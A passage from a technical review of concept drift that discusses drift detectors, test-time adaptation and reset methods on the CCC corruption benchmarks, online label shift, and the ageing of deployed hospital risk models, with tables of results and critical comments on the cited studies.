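The largest gap is incremental drift, which Cerqueira and colleagues left out. A detector's results on mixture drift may not carry over to incremental drift. Most earlier comparisons also left it out. Of the 11 that Aguiar and Cano list, ten tested gradual drift but only three tested incremental drift.

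Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, kept the data in time order and trained a neural network to forecast the workload of machines in Alibaba's data centres. They simulated incremental change by multiplying the data by a factor that rose steadily from 1 to 1.5 over the 301 time steps of the test, and abrupt change by multiplying the data by 1.5 from the midpoint on. They also tested a recurring change and a combination of the first two.

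Three classical detectors were of little use. ADWIN and DDM never raised an alarm for any kind of drift, and Page-Hinkley raised one per test, which barely changed the forecasts. On a second dataset, from software containers, ADWIN and DDM again raised no alarms, and Page-Hinkley raised between zero and five. Page-Hinkley helped after the jump, but under gradual drift the updates triggered by its two alarms made the forecasts worse than not updating.

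Miao and colleagues blame the type of data, because these detectors were designed for a stream of right and wrong answers, while a forecasting error can take any size. The short test is enough to explain ADWIN's result on the first dataset. With the settings they used and 150 observations in each half, the tolerance formula requires a difference of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had scaled the errors so that 1 stood for twice the normal error, so the average error would have had to change by about half its normal size. The jump had a much smaller effect, since a model that updated at every step had an average error only 8% lower than one that never updated. ADWIN's result on the container data is harder to explain, because the jump left the model that never updated with seven times the error of the one that updated at every step. A working ADWIN should have detected that, so the scaling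 or the set-up may have been at fault.

Their own detector raises an alarm when the average of recent errors exceeds the average on validation data. On the machine data, averaged over ten runs, it achieved 71% of the benefit of constant updating after the jump, but only 36% on the ramp. A schedule of one update every eight steps used about as many updates as the detector. The schedule had a lower error on the ramp, 0.1665 against 0.1678, but the detector did slightly better after the jump. On the container data, the detector beat the schedule in every test.

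This detector raised 42 alarms for a single jump, so it works more like a schedule that pauses when errors are low than a test for a change point. It may be reasonable for deciding when to update a model, but its alarms would not show an operator when a change had occurred.

### From detection to recovery

Cerqueira and colleagues also assumed that every label arrives at once. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, tested a system whose labels arrive 50 steps after it requests them. The system monitors changes in the inputs and in the model's confidence, uses a small random sample of labels to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate, and then chooses a response. It can recalibrate or adapt the model, retrain it, return to an earlier version or pass cases to a human. On a stream of small photographs, the shape of the drift had a modest effect:

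| Drift | Steps to detection | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 15 | 58 |
| Gradual, fast ramp | 16 | 63 |
| Gradual, slow ramp | 19 | 72 |
| Recurring, short period | 14 | 61 |
| Recurring, long period | 15 | 60 |

With the slow ramp, detection took four steps longer and recovery took 14 steps longer. Lamaakal and colleagues conclude that gradual drift is mainly a problem of pacing the checks. The estimated error rate approaches the safety limit slowly, so the system requests extra labels and takes corrective action later.

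The figures probably understate how much a slow change delays detection. The ramp is an S-shaped curve, and detection time is counted from its midpoint, when half the data already come from the new distribution. A detector that needed 19 steps from there may have missed a long early phase of the change. Each detection time is also uncertain by about two steps, so the difference between the sudden change and the fast ramp is too small to mean much.

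The recovery times have a more serious problem. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery as the time until the error rate is back within the safety limit, but they also report that the error rate never exceeded that limit in these tests. Every recovery time should therefore be zero. They must have measured one of the two quantities differently, so the recovery column is better read as a rough ordering than as exact durations.

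A separate test on tissue images from several hospitals varied how long the labels took to arrive. Raising the delay from 0 to 100 steps increased detection time only from 20 steps to 21, because the first signs of drift came from unlabelled data. Recovery time rose from 54 steps to 78, because the system had to wait for labels before it could confirm that the model was safe to use again.

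## Experiments on models that adapt while in use

Gradual self-training retrains a model on one large batch after another. Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from the unlabelled inputs it has just classified, often after every 64 images. Most experiments use photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, fog or noise, because researchers can introduce these suddenly or gradually.

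### How small errors make a model collapse

Many methods build on Tent, which makes a model more confident in its own predictions. Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_k × ln p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. A prediction of 70% cat and 30% dog has an entropy of 0.61, one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, and a certain prediction has 0. For each batch, Tent does two things:

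1. It recomputes the averages and variances that the network's batch-normalisation layers use to standardise their inputs.
2. It adjusts the scale and shift that these layers apply afterwards, in the direction that lowers the entropy.

Like self-training, the second step works only if most predictions are right. If the model gives a cat a 70% probability of being a dog, lowering the entropy pushes the prediction further toward "dog". The model becomes a little more likely to mislabel the next similar cat, and more confident when it does, and the next update reinforces the error. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, note that a model can reach zero entropy by always predicting the same class. A model has collapsed when it is less accurate than the same model left unchanged.

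An adapting model can collapse after one abrupt shift, even if the data don't change again. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a toy example with two classes of points in a plane. They rotated the points slightly, added noise mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, and ran Tent for 60,000 updates on these same points. The model improved and stayed accurate with moderate noise, but with stronger noise it improved only at first, then moved past the best solution and began making confident but inaccurate predictions based on the noise.

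In a similar example by Bar and colleagues, minimising entropy made the model collapse even without any shift. Their method, POEM, uses a betting test to check whether the distribution of entropies differs from that on the original data, and updates the model to bring it back. In the same example, POEM left the model almost unchanged when there was no shift and restored its accuracy after a shift.

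### An abrupt sequence and a smooth one

ImageNet-C contains photographs from 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The older long test joins the 15 corruptions at the highest severity into one sequence, with 50,000 images of each, and switches abruptly from one to the next. Press and colleagues built a smooth alternative called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). It applies two corruptions to every image and fades one out while the other fades in:

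1. Corrupt 5,000 images with each pair of corruptions, at severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and measure how accurate an unchanged network is on each combination. This took 463 million corrupted images.
2. Choose a target accuracy for the unchanged network: 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard).
3. Find a path from the first corruption to the second along which the accuracy stays close to the target. Each step either lowers the first severity by 0.25 or raises the second by 0.25.
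4. Show 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each step, then move on to a third corruption, and continue until the run has 7.5 million images.

This is incremental drift, because all images at a given step have the same blend of corruptions. A transition in CCC-Medium takes 34 steps on average, or 68,000 images at the middle speed.

Press and colleagues tested several successors to Tent:

- **ETA** ignores uncertain predictions and those that closely resemble the average of earlier ones.
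- **EATA** is ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.
- **CoTTA** trains the model on labels from a slowly changing copy of itself, and returns 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.
- **RDumb**, their own baseline, runs ETA but resets the model completely every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images.

These are the accuracies with a ResNet-50, a standard image network:

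| Method | Abrupt sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

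ETA was among the best methods on the abrupt sequence but collapsed on CCC-Medium. EATA did not collapse with this network, but it did with a vision transformer, a different type of image model. With the transformer, EATA scored higher than the unchanged model on the abrupt sequence (44.4% against 40.1%) but lower on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%).

RDumb's resets every 1,000 steps discard little useful learning because ETA learns quickly. In tests on separate corruptions, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The resets also leave errors less time to build up.

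### Whether smooth change caused the collapse

Besides being smoother, a CCC run is ten times as long as the abrupt sequence and keeps its difficulty constant, while difficulty on the abrupt sequence varies widely. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2022), in *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*, measured an accuracy of 2% for an unchanged ResNet-50 on one kind of noise and 59% on brightened images, both at the highest severity. Easy stretches such as the brightened images may let a failing model recover.

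CCC also begins with an abrupt shift, because its first images are already at the target difficulty. A model trained on clean photographs therefore doesn't get the easy early steps that gradual self-training relies on.

Difficulty seems to matter more than smoothness. All three CCC levels are smooth, yet ETA did well on Easy and collapsed on the other two. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern for CMF, a 2024 method, which was 48.6% accurate on the abrupt sequence and 40.6% on CCC-Medium, but only 0.9% on CCC-Hard. Sequence length alone doesn't explain collapse either. Tent did not collapse when Press and colleagues ran it on 100 million images with abrupt switches on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs with ten classes.

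CCC's three transition speeds offer a closer test, because the difficulty and the number of images stay the same. Press and colleagues reported only averages over the speeds, but Lim and colleagues reran the methods and listed every run. These are the accuracies on CCC-Medium, averaged over three orders of the corruptions:

| Method | 1,000 images per step (fastest) | 2,000 | 5,000 (slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
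| Unchanged model | 16.9% | 16.8% | 16.9% |
| CoTTA | 9.1% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| ETA | 17.9% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| EATA | 37.2% | 39.1% | 41.2% |
| RDumb | 37.7% | 39.5% | 41.1% |

Slower change raised the accuracy of EATA and RDumb by about 4 points, but it didn't keep CoTTA from failing. It had no consistent effect on ETA, for which the order of the corruptions mattered far more. At the slowest speed, ETA's accuracy was 3%, 21% or 28%, depending on the order. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of speed, because a run of fixed length fits about 220 transitions at the fastest speed and only 44 at the slowest. It also lacks an abrupt version of the same length and difficulty, needed to isolate the effect of smoothness.

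On CCC-Medium, ETA averaged 19.0% in the rerun and 1.1% in the original study. The two studies' results for ETA are close on the abrupt sequence and on CCC-Hard, so the difference on CCC-Medium probably comes from implementation details. ETA's most striking reversal, on CCC-Medium, is therefore less certain than its collapse on CCC-Hard.

### Resetting on a schedule or after a warning

Lim and colleagues argue that RDumb's fixed schedule suits benchmarks whose data change at regular intervals. In practice the timing varies, so a fixed schedule may reset a model that is working well or leave a failing one running. A full reset also erases everything the model has learned during use. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), addresses both problems.

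ASR's trigger looks for predictions that concentrate on a few classes. It averages the model's raw class scores over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities p_k, and calculates

C = Σ p_k × ln p_k.

With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class receives everything. ASR resets the model when C rises above its own running average. After a reset, the running average restarts at a high value to prevent an immediate second reset. As the average falls toward the current C, ordinary fluctuations eventually trigger a reset even in a healthy model, so ASR also works partly like a timer. Lim and colleagues found that some unnecessary resets improved accuracy.

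The reset starts with the layers nearest the output, because wrong labels damage those first. It covers at least half the layers, and more if C is far above its average. Another term in the training loss pulls important weights back toward their earlier adapted values.

Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to ROID, a method that continually mixes some of the original weights back into the adapted model:

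| Method | Abrupt sequence | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 48.6% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 48.0% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 49.5% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

ASR's large advantage is on CCC-Hard. The comparison there slightly favours ASR, because Lim and colleagues tuned its settings on part of a CCC-Hard run, while Press and colleagues had tuned RDumb's interval on abrupt switches. In a test of ASR's components on one order of the corruptions, the complete method reached 21.4% accuracy on CCC-Hard, compared with 17.2% with a fixed reset interval of 20,000 steps and 16.0% with full resets. Always resetting half the layers gave 20.8%, so the rule for choosing how many layers to reset adds little.

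To test the argument about regular change, Lim and colleagues made the duration of each corruption random. These are the results on CCC-Hard for one order of the corruptions:

| Method | Regular durations | Random durations |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| ETA with ASR | 16.0% | 17.6% |
| ROID | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 14.0% | 16.0% |
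| ROID with ASR | 21.2% | 21.6% |

They point out that RDumb's resets no longer helped ROID when the durations were random. The benefit disappeared because ROID without resets improved by 7 points, and accuracy with the resets also rose. RDumb's resets still helped ETA a great deal. On CCC-Easy, random durations lowered the accuracy of ETA with RDumb's resets from 49.5% to 47.4%, while ASR's accuracy barely changed. This is only modest support for the claim that resets at fixed intervals depend on change being regular.

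The evidence that full resets are wasteful is stronger. About 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by 11.6 points on average, and recovery then took 214 batches. A similar share of ASR's resets lowered accuracy, but the average loss was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

Keeping some of the adapted weights matters most when earlier conditions return. Lim and colleagues cycled through four corruptions 20 times, with abrupt switches. From the first cycle to the last, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.0% without resets and from 35.7% to 43.0% with ASR. With RDumb's resets, accuracy stayed at about 36%.

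*SloMo-Fast* (2025) also tests recurring drift and introduces a score for how fast a model adapts after each change. Its own method scored highest, especially when earlier conditions returned. The score increases with the steepness of the rise in accuracy and decreases with the standard deviation of the accuracy curve. A large recovery also increases that standard deviation, which partly offsets the improvement the score is meant to measure.

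### Ramping the severity up and down

Another way to make change gradual is to raise each corruption from severity 1 to 5 and lower it again before starting the next. Marsden and colleagues compared this with abrupt switches between corruptions at severity 5. They measured the error on the severity-5 images in both cases, so the images in the comparison are equally hard:

| Dataset | Tent, abrupt | Tent, ramped | CoTTA, abrupt | CoTTA, ramped |
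|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.7% | 25.1% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 60.9% | 75.9% | 32.5% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 62.6% | 58.9% | 62.7% | 43.1% |

The ramp helped CoTTA on all three datasets, but it helped Tent only on ImageNet-C. The ramped sequences contain nine times as many images, which gives a model more chances to learn and more time to accumulate errors. Marsden and colleagues attribute Tent's decline to the extra length.

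The ramp's extra length probably doesn't explain all of CoTTA's gain on ImageNet-C, because in the study by Press and colleagues CoTTA had an error of 66% on an abrupt sequence slightly longer than the ramp. The ramp's milder images may have helped CoTTA adapt step by step, as the theory of gradual self-training suggests, although the two studies used different training settings.

*Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Qiao and Peng, 2024) reports the opposite result for CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C. CoTTA's error rose from 26.5% with abrupt switches to 41.1% with ramps, and Tent's rose from 35.7% to 64.3%. These increases are more surprising because the averages include the milder images in the ramps.

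Batch size may explain the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues updated the model after every 32 images, while Marsden and colleagues used batches of 200 on this dataset. The smaller batches led to about six times as many updates, each based on noisier information. In the abrupt test, reducing the batch from 128 images to 16 raised CoTTA's error from 21.8% to 33.6% and Tent's from 22.5% to 50.3%. Nguyen and colleagues' proposed method, which prepares the model for unlabelled updates during its original training, was much less sensitive to batch size. Its error fell from 23.0% with abrupt switches to 17.5% with ramps.

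Entropy minimisation may also fail to help when change is gradual. Marsden and colleagues created five simulated drives in which night, fog or rain arrives gradually, and the model has to label every part of the scene. Tent, an entropy minimisation method, did worse on all five than recomputing the batch statistics for each image. A moving average of those statistics did better than recomputing them for each image on four drives, since neighbouring images have similar conditions. It did worse on the fifth, where the car leaves the city for a motorway and the mix of objects changes.

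Two papers from autumn 2026 test adaptation beyond the conditions a model was prepared for. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* trains an adapter only on gradual corruptions and tests it on abrupt ones. After 40 updates, the error was about 58% lower than immediately after the abrupt change. Each update used 15 labelled images, though, so this result is weak evidence of how well the adapter would work without labels. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* exposes walking robots to steadily harder conditions, then returns them to flat ground to check whether they have forgotten how to walk there. It reports that its method, TEMPO, remained effective as the conditions worsened.

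### When only the class frequencies change

In online label shift, class frequencies change over time, but each class keeps the same appearance. Researchers can therefore vary the time pattern of the shift without changing the images. A model can also adapt more safely, because it can estimate the new frequencies without training on its own predicted labels.

Take the earlier fraud model, which catches 60% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. If it now flags 3% of all payments, the share of fraud q must satisfy

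0.6q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.03,

so q is 3.4%. If fraud made up 1% of the training data, the model's probabilities are now too low. Correcting them for the new frequency turns a 20% probability of fraud into about 46%. The estimate always uses the original model and its known error rates, so a bad estimate today doesn't corrupt tomorrow's, as it can with Tent.

Each estimate is noisy, so the learner has to decide how many to average. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested their method, ATLAS, on four patterns of change in the class mix: a straight line from one mix to another, a square wave, a sine wave and random switching.

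A simple calculation illustrates which learners suit which pattern. Suppose the share of one class moves between 0 and 1 over 10,000 rounds, and each round gives an estimate with a variance of 0.04. The waves repeat every 100 rounds, and the random switches come every 50 rounds on average. These are the average squared errors:

| Pattern | Path length | Average of all rounds so far | Last 200 rounds | Last 5 rounds |
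|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0003 | 0.008 |
| Square wave | 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| Sine wave | 200 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| Random switching | about 200 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.031 |

The long window has the lower error on the straight line, and the short window has the lower error on the other three patterns. The square and sine waves have the same path length, but the short window's error is three times as high on the square wave because the old class mix stays in the average after every jump. The straight line is easier mainly because its path is so short, so comparing it with the waves reflects the effect of path length as much as that of smoothness.

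ATLAS does not need a window chosen in advance. It runs several learners with different step sizes and combines them, giving more weight to those that have done well. It achieves the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) regret rate from the section on learning theory without needing to know V. A second version uses past estimates as hints about what comes next, which helps with gradual or periodic change. In the example, averaging the estimates from the same point in the last ten cycles would reduce the error on both waves to 0.004, but this would not work for random switching, which has no cycle. The experiments by Bai and colleagues support both the combination of learners and the use of hints.

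An earlier paper, *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021), used CIFAR-10 photographs and switched between a mix of mostly dogs and one of mostly cats. The switches came at regular intervals in one test and at increasingly long intervals in another. A third test kept the new mix constant. Online gradient descent matched or beat the best fixed classifier under all three patterns.

ATLAS updates the model's weights, whereas Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, correct only its output probabilities. Their method averages estimates of the class mix over periods in which the mix changes little, and achieves the same regret rate as ATLAS. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including decision trees. Across simulated patterns and real data, it often improved accuracy by 1 to 3% over the best alternatives. They also found that methods that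 retrain the model need more data than those that correct its outputs.

All these methods fail if the classes start to look different. Suppose fraudsters change their tactics and the model now catches only 40% of frauds. If the true share of fraud is still 3.4%, the model flags 2.3% of payments, and applying the old error rates to that figure gives an estimated fraud share of 2.2%. The model is already missing more frauds, and the correction now raises a 20% probability of fraud to only about 36% instead of 46%.

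## Records from hospitals and businesses

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided when and how the data changed. Records of deployed models usually start when a model's score worsens, and someone has to work out the cause afterwards. The most detailed records come from hospitals, where models predict outcomes such as death, sepsis or the need for a bed.

These records track a model's discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, usually measured by the AUC. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. Of the patients given a 10% risk, for example, about one in ten should have the outcome. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but it would make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated.

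### Slow drift in hospital risk models

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them, unchanged, on the next nine years of admissions. The models maintained their discrimination, but all seven came to overestimate the risk.

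*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models' AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would end up overestimating the rate by 24%. But the falling rate can't fully explain the drift, because overestimation kept growing in the regression models while it stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues link this difference to changes in how patients' characteristics related to kidney injury. They inferred both causes afterwards by comparing trends, so other changes over the same years could have contributed.

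A model's type does not reliably predict how fast it will drift. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, one regression, which had a penalty that keeps its coefficients small, drifted about as little as the random forest.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

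| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted divided by observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Predictions and outcomes diverged because patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised the predicted risk, while fewer of them died, probably because care improved. If the predicted risk had stayed at 5.6%, the final ratio would have been 2.0, so the change in patients accounts for about half of the increase.

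Yearly figures like these can't establish that the drift was smooth, because averaging can make a jump look gradual. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026) used monthly figures instead. It followed four systems in one large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, with no retraining or threshold changes. The table includes the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

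| System | AUC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Kopanitsa describes the decline as gradual and concludes that calibration fails before discrimination. This fits systems A and B well. But in system D, the AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest fall of the four. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated that system's decline.

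The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. For example, recent vital signs or laboratory results were increasingly unavailable when the model made its prediction. This association is useful for monitoring because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, while a confirmed diagnosis for system C took two to eight weeks. The evidence that missing inputs caused the decline is weaker, because each system provides only about two years of data, and over such a short period many things that steadily worsen will appear related.

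Other models have held up much better over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) describes models that were each trained on a single year of Hong Kong data, from 2008 to 2017, and tested on patients from 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with the oldest data and 0.878 with the newest, and the highest, 0.881, came from the 2013 data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports stable AUCs for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to affect the models' clinical usefulness. Such results are probably under-represented in the literature, since researchers have little reason to write a paper about a model that keeps working.

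### A new record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software its intensive care units used to record patients' measurements. The code for heart rate, for instance, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that used item 211 as an input would get no values from the new system, even though the patients had not changed.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the damage using 21,877 intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012, part of the public MIMIC-III dataset. They trained models to predict death from the first 24 hours of data, retrained them every year on all earlier years, and tested them on the following year. They also tried a version in which clinical experts had sorted the 181 raw measurements into 68 groups, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate. The table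 gives the largest fall in AUC from the first test year to any later one:

| Model | Raw items | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a neural network that handles missing values | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw items, performance fell rapidly after the switch, and yearly retraining did not fix it quickly. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. One likely reason for the slow recovery is that most of the training records still used the old codes. Discarding old data after a large jump, as learning theory recommends, would waste good information here, because the old records still show which heart rates are dangerous. Translating the codes keeps that information. A hospital also knows in advance when it will replace its software, so it can prepare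 the translation before the switch and does not need a detector to find the date.

Not every change in equipment or routine matters this much. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues studied a model that predicted death within two weeks for patients on general medical wards in seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in February 2015, and this caused no detectable shift. But when one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, the shift was detectable, and the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A monitor that tracks only test results could miss a change in how often doctors order the tests.

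### The first wave of COVID-19

The pandemic is the usual example of an abrupt shift, but weekly figures show that it took about a month to reach its full effect on one widely used model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients who may have sepsis. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case:

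| Weeks after first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The table shows two overlapping changes. In the first week, the number of alerts barely changed, and the share rose only because the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. The number of alerts then rose, and by week 5 it was 63% higher than in week 0. If patient numbers had fallen just as much but the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share in week 3 would have been 14% instead of 21%.

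Whether this change counts as abrupt depends on how often the model is checked. It was a jump for a team that reviews its model once a year, but a monitor that checked every patient daily would have recorded a gradual change, because the three-week transition covered more than 150,000 patient-days. The averages may also smooth out sharper changes at individual hospitals, especially the smaller ones, where the pattern varied more.

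The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Many of the remaining patients were severely ill, so the model may have been working as designed while producing more alerts than the staff could use.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) measured the performance of a model for detecting 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. They used 239,235 X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, dated 2016 to 2020. The model's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19. A monitor that used no labels checked for changes in compressed versions of the images together with the model's predictions. It raised two delayed alarms,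 one after the wave began and another after it ended.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. This is true, but a hospital mainly needs to know about drift that affects patients, and the steady AUC could mean that the alarm was unnecessary. The AUC could also have measured the wrong thing. COVID-19 was not among the 14 labels, so the model could still recognise fluid in the lungs well while its usefulness for the new disease went unmeasured. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that software too. An average over 14 conditions can also hide a decline in one of them. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single conditions were more sensitive.

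In tests that artificially altered the mix of patients, their monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but missed increases in patients over 65 until they reached 30%. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it missed increases of up to 50%. The pandemic test used samples of only 500, so COVID-19 must have changed the images far more than these shifts in sex did.

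That test also compared each month's images with a reference set from shortly before, with a 30-day gap between them. As the section on detection theory showed, a moving reference works well for detecting a jump but can miss a slow change completely. The alarm at the end of the wave fits this design, because by then the reference consisted of pandemic images.

The length of the window also affected what the Toronto model's monitor detected. When Subasri and colleagues compared the whole pandemic period with the time before it, they found no shift. With a rolling 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

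### How models age

The hospital records each follow a few models through one stretch of history. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for general patterns by simulating thousands of deployments. They used 32 datasets: delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. For each dataset and each of four types of model, they repeated these steps:

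1. Pick a random deployment date and train the model on the year of data before it.
2. Pick a random age for the model, from zero up to half the length of the dataset.
3. Test the model on data from that later time, and divide its squared error by its squared error at deployment.

Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. This is often quoted as a general rate of decline, but 26 of the 32 datasets are about flights or shares, so it mostly describes those two. The curves took several shapes:

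- **Steady decline:** the error grew no faster than a straight line, and sometimes fell back for a while.
- **Sudden failure:** the error stayed low for a long time and then shot up. One neural network worked well for about a year before failing, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate.
- **Growing variance:** the typical error stayed fairly low, but the gap between good and bad cases widened.
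- **Seasonal swings:** the error rose and fell over the year. On the weather data, a neural network trained on only three months had higher peaks than one trained on a full year.

The sudden failures are not evidence of abrupt drift. Vela and colleagues deliberately chose datasets in which the quantity to be predicted did not change abruptly. They also plotted error against the model's age rather than the calendar date, so the effect of a single event would be spread across many model ages in the plot.

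A smooth trend can produce such a curve by itself. A random forest predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it can't predict a price above the highest one in that data. Suppose the highest price is €100, the model's usual squared error is 4, and the share price passes €100 and then rises by €1 a month. After two months the squared error has doubled to 8, and after six months it is 40, ten times the original. A linear model could have followed the trend upwards.

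Each curve combines models deployed at many different dates, so the growing variance means that some deployments eventually went much better than others. A company with a single model will experience only one of these histories, and it can't learn much from the median about which one.

A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. Vela and colleagues argue that model ageing is separate from drift in the data, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. They are right that the choice of model matters a great deal, but their results are better understood as showing that some models are much more sensitive than others to the same drift, including drift too subtle to notice on a chart.

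### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Some organisations update their models on a fixed schedule. QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk, is updated every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021). Two studies from 2026 tested how often models need to be updated when they predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed.

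*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replayed several years of children's visits. Without retraining, the AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was 0.838 and the bed error was 1.78. But monthly retraining worked about as well. Over the whole simulation, the bed error averaged 2.57 with weekly retraining, 2.61 with fortnightly and 2.73 with monthly, and these differences were not statistically significant.

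*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers 2018 to 2023 and reports an average AUC of 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Most of the decline came between 2020 and 2022. Retraining therefore helped more than the six-year average in those years and less in the others.

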